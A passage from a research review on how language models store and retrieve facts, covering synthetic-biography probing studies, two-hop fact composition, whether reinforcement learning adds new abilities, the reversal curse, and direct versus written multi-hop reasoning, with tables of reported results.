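To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict each fact from the network's internal activity as it read a biography. After pretraining on one wording, a probe predicted the employer with about 2% accuracy until just before the employer's name appeared, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. A question gives the person's name without those sentences, so the model cannot find the answer. After pretraining on five shuffled wordings, the probes could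 predict all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the biography.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that later tuning may never make badly stored facts usable. However, two of their other results suggest this problem is less severe in ordinary models. When they mixed the practice questions into pretraining, the model answered 86.6% of the test questions even with one biography per person. In another experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and asked practice questions only about them. Accuracy on the people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about those people had not changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

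Real pretraining text describes many people in many ways, so a model may learn a general way of attaching facts to names. It could then store a fact in a usable form even if it has seen that fact in only one wording. This could explain why later studies disagree. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses the same kind of biographies, also treats varied wording as crucial. But *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that language models can generalize from facts they first memorized by rote, which should be impossible if rote learning always stored facts in an unusable form.

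The storage problem is therefore most likely to affect unusual kinds of obscure facts. It might help explain why reinforcement learning did not improve Yang and colleagues' SimpleQA scores, but nobody has checked how the pretraining text worded the facts that SimpleQA tests.

### From recall to simple operations

Storing facts well may not be enough for a model to use them. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) started with models trained on five shuffled biographies of each person, which could recall nearly all birth dates and 98% of fields of study. They fine-tuned them to answer questions that required one simple operation on a fact, such as whether a person was born in an even month. They also gave each of 100 fields of study an arbitrary luck score from 0 to 99 and asked which of two people had the luckier field.

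Some models were trained only on direct answers. Others were trained on both direct answers and answers that first stated the relevant fact, such as "October" before saying whether the month is even. The table gives accuracy in percent on new people after training on 50,000 others.

| Question | Guessing | Practised direct answers only, tested directly | Practised both, tested directly | Practised both, wrote the fact first |
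|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Whose birth month is later in the year? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| What remains when the field's luck score is divided by 5? | 20.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 99.3 |
| Whose field is luckier? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| How far apart are the luck scores? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

The last column shows that the models had learned both the fields of study and the luck scores. The last three rows show that they could hardly combine the two unless they first wrote down the field. Practice with written facts barely improved their direct answers. If larger models behave the same way, training a model to reason in writing could greatly improve its thinking scores but leave its direct answers almost unchanged.

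The first row is an exception. Direct accuracy on even months was 75.9% with 10,000 people in training and 95.3% with 50,000. A model can therefore learn a direct operation in post-training if there are few possible values, such as the 12 months, and very many examples. The 100 fields of study were too many. In a larger version of the experiment, accuracy at comparing fields was still close to chance even after 2.5 million training examples.

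Allen-Zhu and Li also tried tuning the models to recall single facts before training them on these operations, but it made almost no difference. This suggests that the better recall Yang and colleagues achieved would not by itself help a model reason with the facts. The test is weak, however, because the biographies had already made the facts easy to recall. All the tuning was also supervised, so the experiment does not show what reinforcement learning would do.

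Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, applies these findings to post-training in general, arguing that teaching a model such operations after pretraining would take so much training that it would amount to more pretraining. He cites an earlier experiment in the series with a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions. The model could not learn to correct mistakes through LoRA, and tuning all the weights worked only if it went on for about as long as pretraining. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends including simple reasoning examples in pretraining well before the model has trained on a trillion tokens. He acknowledges that adding such skills later is possible but would take a lot of training, and that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a base model can do.

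The paper has no post-training experiment of its own. It compares 64 base models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. In one test, the prompt gave the birth years of three people, matched each of three others to someone on the list born in the same year, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and every other model scored within 5 percentage points of guessing.

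That test puts all the facts in the prompt, so it does not measure out-of-context reasoning. Its results do suggest that models are very slow to learn how to connect facts from ordinary web text. Newer base models such as Olmo 3, which were trained on more text and on written reasoning before post-training, may do better.

### Two stored facts

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, extended the biographies to two-hop questions. They gave each of 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy, so they could ask, for example, where Marcus Halloway's friend was born. In this question, the bridge entity is the friend, Delia Crane. The models had to answer directly.

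All the models were trained on five shuffled biographies of each person. After fine-tuning on single-fact questions, they answered about 97% of such questions about people not covered in the fine-tuning, but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning data and training with LoRA raised two-hop accuracy to 8% for the group that included the people in those questions and left it at 1% for everyone else. Tuning all the weights instead raised that group's two-hop accuracy to 99%, but the model had memorized its training answers, and its accuracy on single facts about everyone else fell to 1%.

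The researchers then changed the pretraining. They divided the people into two groups of 50,000, with friends and enemies always in the same group. For the "exposed" group, pretraining also included combined facts in several formats, some with the friend's name and some without it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The held-out group had only ordinary biographies. They fine-tuned the model on two-hop questions about three-quarters of the exposed people, and the table shows accuracy on the remaining exposed people and on the held-out group. All figures are for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model.

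| Combined facts in pretraining | Exposed people, two-hop | Held-out people, two-hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sentences that name the friend | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sentences that do not name the friend | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Structured records that do not name the friend | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Sentences and records, with and without the name | 0.76 | 0.01 |

A Llama-style model scored 0.78 on exposed people but also stayed near 0.01 on the held-out group. Scores on three-hop questions stayed near 0.01 or 0.02 for everyone.

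The high scores for exposed people are weak evidence that the models combined facts. The sentence about Marcus Halloway's friend already states the answer to the two-hop question, so a model could store "Halloway's friend, birth city, Ashford" as a single fact and recall it. That would explain why the models failed on three-hop questions, and why sentences naming the friend did not help on their own, since a model can complete those sentences using facts it has stored about Delia Crane. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

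The 0.76 figure may also be too high. In a separate analysis, the same type of model answered 60% of the two-hop questions when it could answer both single questions. It had 99% accuracy on single facts in the main results, so its two-hop score should be much closer to 0.60 than to 0.76.

The result for held-out people is more informative. In the version without combined facts, the models learned nearly all the single facts and were trained on hundreds of thousands of two-hop questions about other people, but they never learned to combine facts about held-out people. Their two-hop accuracy on this group was 1% at 124, 354 and 774 million parameters.

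Those models are tiny, though, and much larger ones can answer some two-hop questions directly. Karmim and colleagues also did not try reinforcement learning, which they name as a possible solution. Their synthetic text might also lack a useful feature of real documents, where related facts often appear close together. This could prepare a model to combine the facts even when no sentence states the combination.

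### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same question arises in a wider dispute about reasoning models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one or a few attempts, but their base models solved more when allowed many (pass@k at large k). The base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities and that the base model sets the limit. They found that distillation, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning from the teacher.

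A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at large k if training helps with some problems at the expense of others. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it always solves one and never the other. Its pass@1 rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but its pass@64 falls from more than 0.99 to 0.5. In Yang and colleagues' work on factual recall, the trained models' lead also shrank as the number of samples grew.

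Researchers can't tell from released models whether reinforcement learning created an ability or brought out one the model had already learned, because they don't know what was in the training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled both pretraining and reinforcement learning in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on invented arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every written step was correct, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

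On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. When the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, it also improved pass@128 on problems longer than 10 operations, by up to 42%. The base model solved these training problems only some of the time. Training on problems it already solved easily, or on problems of 17 to 20 operations that it almost never solved, worked less well. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be right about different problems.

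Zhang, Neubig and Yue also found that reinforcement learning could carry an ability into a new setting, such as from problems about animals in a zoo to problems about teachers in a school, only if pretraining had included enough basic problems from the new setting. Pretraining covered one setting fully but included only the simplest two-operation problems from the other. When these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry longer reasoning into the second setting. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on problems of 20 operations, with gains in pass@128 of up to 60%.

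Knowing the individual steps may still not be enough. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. In that order, they turn 40718 into 07184 and then into 37184. Qu gave some models a few supervised examples that combined the operations, then trained all the models with the same amount of GRPO. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent on new combinations, before and after GRPO.

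| Supervised training before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Both operations, never combined | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 47.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

In the second row, every model could perform each operation almost perfectly, but two of the three learned nothing from GRPO because they never produced a correct combination for it to reward. The third, Gemma, had also failed all the test problems before GRPO, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to learn from GRPO.

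The gains extended beyond the first attempt. With 300 combined examples, GRPO raised Qwen2.5's pass@64 from 53.3% to 97.1%, so the model could now solve problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a similar limit on strategies. In their arithmetic problems, the model either applies a series of steps to a known number or works out an unknown starting number from the result. Working forward suits the first kind, and working backward suits the second. They taught an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B one or both strategies on problems of two to five steps, then trained it with GRPO on problems of six to nine steps.

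Models that had learned only the forward strategy levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and those with only the backward strategy at about 50%. Models that had learned both reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which strategy to use for each kind of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge during reinforcement learning.

Other results suggest a larger role for reinforcement learning. Qu cites a study by Yuan and colleagues in which models knew individual functions but had not seen them combined. Reinforcement learning taught the models to combine the functions in ways that carried over to new cases. Qu also describes a study by Bansal and colleagues in which applying reinforcement learning directly to partly pretrained models could improve results at large k, whereas supervised tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended only to sharpen them. The order of post-training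 steps may therefore affect whether the base model appears to set a limit.

These experiments support the weaker claim that reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do when it starts. That ability need not come from pretraining. Qu added the missing ability through supervised tuning, as did Krishnamurthy and colleagues, and Qu needed only 100 examples to make a difference. In these tasks, the prompt also contained all the information, and the models could write out their steps. The failures on luck scores and friends' birthplaces, by contrast, involved stored facts and direct answers, and supervised tuning did not fix them even with far more examples.

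### What the view predicts

For direct answering, the view predicts that reinforcement learning will improve recall of facts that pretraining stored well, as Yang and colleagues found. It also predicts that D(reasoning) − D(instruction-tuned) will be close to zero on two-hop questions when the models can already recall each fact separately.

Both this view and the view that reasoning models learn to search their memory predict that the gains with thinking can be large. They differ on what the base model can do. If pretraining sets the limit, a base model with a good prompt or enough attempts should produce most of the successful written answers that the reasoning model gives. If the reasoning model kept a large lead even when both models had many attempts, that would count against this view.

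Such comparisons can't settle the question if supporters can attribute every success to an ability too rare to observe. A correct answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 97% chance of never appearing in 256 samples. But a training run with 400,000 attempts, about as many as Yang and colleagues made with 10,000 questions, would produce around 40 successes if every question had such an answer. Researchers would have to decide in advance how many attempts the base model gets before they treat an ability as absent.

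Karmim and colleagues' invented people allow a clearer test. Researchers could use reinforcement learning to train a model to answer two-hop questions directly about the exposed people, then test it on the held-out people. If accuracy on the held-out people rose from, say, 1% to 30% with no change in recall of single facts, post-training would have taught the model to combine facts it had never read in combination. That would refute the claim that a model must read a person's facts in combination during pretraining before it can combine them itself. The test should start with the model that already answers most two-hop questions about exposed people. A model that began with almost no correct two-hop answers would have mostly lucky guesses to learn from, so if its accuracy stayed at 1%, that would be weak evidence for the claim.

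## Reversed facts

A reversed question needs only one stored fact, so it is a simpler test than a two-hop question. If post-training improved out-of-context reasoning in general, models should get better at reversal even when they answer directly.

### The original experiments

Berglund and colleagues named the failure on such questions the reversal curse. In their training text, the name always came before the description for 30 invented people, and the description always came first for 30 others. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of people appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. The table shows the percentage of questions that the largest GPT-3 base model answered correctly after fine-tuning.

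| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is low partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder for a description than for a name. The zeros are more informative. When the researchers gave the model a description and measured the probability of each name, the right name was no more likely than a random one. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs of each, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. Training on more text did not help, nor did using a different model, Llama-7B.

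They also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for 33% of the pairs. The second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered in the first direction, so its success on the same facts fell from 100% to 33%, rather than from 79%.

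Post-training could have caused some of this drop by teaching GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested Llama-1 base models. These were also much better at naming parents than children, so the failure does not depend on post-training.

### Why training works in one direction

A model that reads "A is B" in training learns to predict each part of the sentence from what comes before it. Training raises the sum

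log p(A) + log p(is | A) + log p(B | A is)

The last term links the two names through the probability of B after A. Answering a reversed question depends on the probability of A after B, which does not appear in the sum. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about B to the network's representation of A, but need not add information about A to its representation of B.

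In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe this for a one-layer network, whose stored associations form a table Y. The entry Y(B, A) measures how strongly seeing A supports predicting B. Training on "A is B" strengthens Y(B, A), but answering the reversed question depends on Y(A, B), a different entry. They cite a 2024 proof by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues that, under simplifying assumptions, training can bring the forward probability close to 1 while the reverse probability never rises above chance. The proof illustrates the problem but doesn't establish what happens in large models, which have many layers.

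Reversal is easy when the fact is in the context because the model doesn't need a stored link. It can find the description in the text and copy the name beside it. In the test by Berglund and colleagues, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, did this almost perfectly after three worked examples. Ordinary documents often state a fact in both orders within a few sentences, which gives models practice at reversing facts in the context.

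*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama, trained to predict text from left to right, scored 0%. Left-to-right prediction therefore seems to be a large part of the cause of the reversal failure.

Training on more text reduces the problem for famous facts, which appear in both orders somewhere, but not for rare ones. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem would persist even if a model trained on the entire internet, because a large share of facts appear only a few times. To address this, they train the model on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

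### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Newer models answer most reversed questions about real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using ten questions per fact and eight responses per question. They treated the order of names in the Wikipedia article as the likely order in the training text. For example, according to the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, three former members of the band Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The direct question is who the bassist was, and the reverse question is which band Paterson formed with them.

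They graded a question by the share of correct responses among those that were clearly right or wrong:

g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model counts as having encoded a fact if it can reproduce the fact when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. In one version of this test, the model continues the text, and the other version adds a question. The model needs g above 0.5 on at least one version. To count as knowing the fact, it needs g above 0.5 on all four ordinary questions, two wordings of the direct question and two of the reverse. The researchers tested encoding only without thinking, but tested knowing both with and without it.

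The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they still failed to recall 25% to 33% of all facts (26% to 34% in another passage of the paper). In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mostly helps models recall facts they have already encoded.

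The table gives percentages of all facts, except in the last column, which divides the third percentage by the difference between the first two. "Prompted" models had no special training in thinking; the researchers just asked them to reason step by step.

| Model | Thinking | Encoded | Encoded and known directly | Encoded and known only with thinking | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
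| GPT-5 | Trained | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 64 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Trained | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 58 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Trained | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompted | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Prompted | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 11 |

Models trained to think recovered more of the missing facts than models prompted to think, but the prompted group includes much weaker models. Comparing Gemini-2.5-Pro with GPT-4.1 is fairer, since they encoded and directly recalled similar shares of the facts. Thinking recovered 42% of the missing facts for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 34% for GPT-4.1, a much smaller difference than between GPT-5 and Gemma. These shares also overstate the net benefit of thinking, because they do not subtract facts that a model recalled directly but got wrong after thinking.

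The models differed more clearly in consistency. In those trained to think, thinking raised both the chance that at least one of eight responses was correct and the chance that nearly all eight were. Prompting the Gemma models to think raised the first chance but lowered the second, perhaps because it mainly made their answers more varied. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both. Calderon and colleagues suggest that models may need training to recall facts reliably through thinking, but they acknowledge that the model families also differ in size, data and other post-training.

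Nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions. Without thinking, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about facts it had encoded. Thinking added about 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse questions, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. It also narrowed the gap for most of the other models, including GPT-4.1, which was only prompted to think. Thinking can therefore help with reversal even without reasoning training.

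Failures to reverse explain only part of what GPT-5 did not know directly. The reported rates imply that about 18% of its encoded facts failed only on reverse questions, 9% only on direct questions and 8% on both, so some facts were easier to recall in the supposedly reversed order. A single Wikipedia article may not present a fact in the order that the model read most often, so this test probably mixes facts that the model learned in only one direction with many that it learned in both.

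### Listing candidates and checking them

A model that thinks before answering can answer a reversed question even if it has stored the fact in only one direction. It writes down a possible name, recalls facts about that person and compares them with the description in the question. If they don't match, it tries another name. This way, the model only has to recall descriptions from names, which is the order it saw in training.

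Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to propose names and check them in its reasoning. They first fine-tuned it on 120 of the invented people from the original reversal experiments. For 60 of them, the training text always gave the name before the description. They also trained the model to name people from the set at random, so that each name had some chance of coming up. A stronger model then wrote a few examples of this reasoning, which Gemini learned to imitate. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on questions about 30 of the 60 people and tested the model on the other 30.

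One test question described a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The model first considered Cassidy Hammond, but rejected that name after recalling that Hammond had designed a floating city. It rejected a hoverboard racer, a mystery writer and an astronaut in the same way, and considered more than a dozen other people before it found the diver. It also returned to Hammond and the writer after rejecting them, so the search was inefficient.

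The fine-tuned model failed on these questions when it answered without thinking, even with up to 16 attempts. It did clearly better with thinking and reinforcement learning, but its accuracy on a single attempt remained low, and well below what the model achieved with the training text in its context.

The search can fail because the model never lists the right name, recalls the wrong description for it, or accepts a wrong name first. Suppose the model lists 40 of the 120 names at random, recalls the right person's description 90% of the time and wrongly accepts 1% of the other people it checks. The right name is on the list a third of the time, with about 20 wrong names before it on average. The chance of success is then roughly 1/3 × 0.9 × 0.99^20, or 25%. Most failures occur because the right name is not on the list.

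Real questions can have far more possible answers. A model looking for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son cannot check every famous person, and starting with people called Pfeiffer would not lead it to Tom Cruise. Listing works best when the question limits the candidates. The question about Bobby Paterson does this by mentioning Friends Again, which may help the model recall related Scottish bands. Calderon and colleagues do not show how often their models used such a search. Some of the benefit they found could instead come from extra computation and from recalling related facts, which also help models recall single facts in the usual order.

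Chaudhry and colleagues also tested facts about invented categories, such as which kinds of animal belong to a larger group. Some reversed questions could also be answered from other stored facts, and thinking helped much more on these than on questions where the model could only invert a single fact. The benefit carried over to a second set of facts on which the model had received no reinforcement learning, so it had learned a way of using stored facts that was not specific to the first set.

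These results support the view that reasoning training can teach a model to search its memory in writing. The model imitated examples of this method before reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning alone would produce it. Chaudhry and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li's models could not answer reversed questions even when they wrote out their reasoning, so writing alone may not be enough. Because the method relies on written reasoning, it does not count as out-of-context reasoning.

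### What multiple choice can show

Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall and that models do store the association in both directions. Their main evidence is that reverse questions are no longer harder than direct ones when both are multiple-choice. When models answered in this format without thinking, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers reason that a model that lacked the reversed association should have difficulty in any format.

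However, a multiple-choice question supplies the candidates. If "Love and Money" is one of four options, a model can recall each band's members and choose the band that had Bobby Paterson. This requires only the association from band to bassist, which the encoding test already measured.

An earlier experiment shows that models probably do this. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on the invented people. All the questions in the table give a description and ask for the name. This reverses the learned order for people whose names came first in training and matches it for the others. Open answers are scored by how many of the right words they contain, and guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

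| Model | Name first in training: open question | Name first: multiple choice | Description first in training: open question | Description first: multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 64.8 | 93.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.7 | 78.3 | 86.1 | 31.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 75.4 | 94.2 | 22.3 |

When the models had learned a person's name before the description, they could not produce the name from the description, but they usually recognized it among four options. For people whose descriptions came first, they could produce the name but did little better than chance at picking it from the options. The second result suggests that success at multiple choice depends on the direction in which a model has stored the association. The models may start from the names offered and try to recall a description for each, which would fail for these people because the models had learned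 only the link from description to name.

When Lin and colleagues asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, most of the facts they wrote began with a name. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" from a text that put the description before his name. When it had to choose the composer from four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. Longer training did not solve the problem. Practice questions about other people improved the answers about those people, but answers about everyone else stayed near chance.

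The multiple-choice results therefore show a limited ability to reason out of context, but they do not establish that models store facts in both directions. The question listed the candidates, so the models did not have to think of them. However, the models chose an option without writing anything first, so they must have compared the description with stored facts about the candidates internally.

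### One stored fact or two

The claim that reversal is only a recall problem also depends on how Calderon and colleagues define encoding. In both of their encoding tests, as in the direct question, the answer is the entity that comes later in the article. A model that had stored the fact only in that direction would pass, and they would then count its failure on the reverse question as a failure to recall an encoded fact. Classifying the failure this way therefore doesn't show that the model had stored the fact in the reverse direction.

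Training experiments suggest that models learn the two directions separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested methods that train a model to restore hidden words. For an ordinary left-to-right model, each training example was a copy of the sentence with some words missing, followed by the complete sentence. If the name is missing from the first copy, the model has to use the description there to predict the name in the complete sentence. The table shows reversal accuracy in percent, including for models that never had to restore the name.

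| Test | Fill-in-the-blank model | Left-to-right model with hidden words | Either model, name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The network succeeded only when it had been trained to predict the name from the description. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared its internal activity for each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier often could not tell whether a difference in activity was between a fact and its reverse or between a fact and some other fact. This fits the idea that the two are stored as separate entries, though the researchers caution that a more complex link could exist. The distance measurements cover only 20 facts.

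Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order, have less trouble with reversal, but the theory for them leads to a similar conclusion. When such a model learns to fill the blank in "___ is B" with A, it strengthens Y(A, B), the association that a left-to-right model leaves unchanged. Jeon and colleagues show that a question with the words in the opposite order can use the same association, because associations in their one-layer model do not depend on the words' positions. The model must still have learned to predict A from B first.

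A model can learn to reverse a fact without seeing that fact in both directions. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained ordinary left-to-right networks on some facts in both directions and others in one. Each person or other entity had a single symbol instead of a name made of several tokens. With 50,000 entities shown in both directions, the networks scored about 0.95 on unseen reversed questions, on a scale where 1 means that the right answer always ranked first. The networks trained for up to three million steps, and the score comes from the best point in training, so it is somewhat optimistic.

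Wang and Sun suggest that ordinary names cause difficulty because the network represents a person it reads about differently from a person it is about to name, and so fails to treat the two as the same person. If they are right, the reversal curse comes from how current models learn rather than being inevitable when predicting the next word. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for this in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. By changing only the fine-tuning data, they raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversal tasks from almost zero to 50%.

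Models fail to reverse facts even when they understand the relations involved. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models on family relations between invented people. After reading only that A is the father of B, a model could correctly answer who the son of A is. This requires knowing how "father" and "son" are related, but A still comes before B, as it did in training. Accuracy fell sharply when the question gave B and asked for A.

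The findings on recall disagree partly because they concern different facts. GPT-5 has probably read many Wikipedia facts in both orders, so it may have a weak reverse association that thinking helps it use. A model that has read a fact in only one order may have no such association. The clearest evidence comes from the invented people, where the right name was no more likely than a random one and extra attempts did not help. Calderon and colleagues cannot separate the two cases without knowing how often each order occurred in training.

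The distinction matters for reinforcement learning. If a model gives the right name in 5% of its direct answers, training can reinforce those answers. If it only guesses among 120 names, a group of eight answers will still include the right one about 6% of the time (1 − (119/120)^8). Rewarding such a guess could teach the model that answer but might not help it reverse other facts.

### Before and after post-training

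No published study appears to have compared the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of one model on reversed facts with thinking off. Berglund and colleagues found the gap in both Llama-1 base models and the chat model GPT-3.5, but these had different pretraining. Calderon and colleagues turned thinking on and off in the same models, which isolates the effect of thinking but not that of earlier training. Coda-Forno and colleagues used base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, but trained them with different methods.

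Chaudhry and colleagues come closest, because they also applied reinforcement learning without thinking to the facts about invented categories. This improved overall scores, but those scores count every correct item in a list, including items the model had read in training, so the improvement does not show that the model got better at reversal. The starting model had also already been trained to reason. The researchers did not run this comparison on the invented celebrities.

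The missing comparison may matter less for newly learned facts, because base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models all do very badly at reversing them. Direct accuracy on reversed questions about the invented people was close to zero for GPT-3 base models and for the instruction-tuned models that Lin and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, also failed when it answered without thinking. Neither instruction tuning nor reasoning training seems to give a model a general ability to reverse facts it learns afterwards.

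In all these experiments, the models learned the facts after any instruction tuning or reasoning training. Normally, the model already stores the facts when post-training begins. Post-training could then make a weak reverse association easier to recall, much as Yang and colleagues found for ordinary questions about single facts, but nobody seems to have tested this.

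## Two-hop questions answered with and without written reasoning

When a model fails to reverse a fact, it may not have stored the fact in the direction it needs. On a two-hop question, a model can have stored both facts in the right direction and still answer wrongly, because it has to use the first fact to find the second. In 2024, models failed most such questions when they answered without written reasoning. By late 2026, the best models could combine four or five facts without it, and researchers disagree about why.

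### What a direct answer requires

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses, as one example, a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". A model that can write out its reasoning first states that John Lennon performed the song, and then only has to recall who his wife was. If it must answer at once, its first words have to be "Yoko Ono".

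To do that, the network has to find the bridge entity, Lennon, partway through a single forward pass. The network is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. When the model reads the word "Imagine", its lower layers can resolve the phrase to John Lennon. Higher layers then have to use that result to recall Yoko Ono and carry her name to the end of the question, where the answer starts.

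The order of the layers matters because a model seems to store each fact mainly in a few neighbouring layers. If the link from "Imagine" to Lennon is in layer 20 and the link from Lennon to Ono is in layer 10, the model has already passed the layer it needs for Ono by the time it finds Lennon. Writing "John Lennon" down removes this problem, because the model then starts again from the bottom layer with his name as input.

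If facts were spread evenly across the layers, two of them would be in a usable order half the time. Balesni and colleagues therefore reason that a model with no other difficulty should answer about 50% of two-hop questions directly, or more if it stores some facts in several places. By the same reasoning, accuracy would fall to about 17% for chains of three facts, which can come in six orders, and 4% for chains of four, which can come in 24, because only one order works.

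### Right answers without any joining

A correct answer does not prove that a model joined two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But a model may have read "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it associates them directly. It may also answer "United States" because that phrase often completes sentences about a country. In other questions a name reveals the answer, as when a question depends on which country the University of Washington is in. The researchers found that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset allowed such shortcuts.

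They built a new dataset, SOCRATES, to exclude them. They could not inspect most models' training text, so they searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections instead and dropped any question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document. They also removed questions whose answer was easy to guess from part of the starting entity's name, which left 7,232 questions. They then scored each model only on questions for which it knew both facts, and left out any it might guess without seeing the starting entity.

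The results for 41 models depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a certain university is, the best models answered more than 80% correctly without written reasoning, compared with about 6% when it was a year. With written reasoning, scores were much higher and varied far less between types of question.

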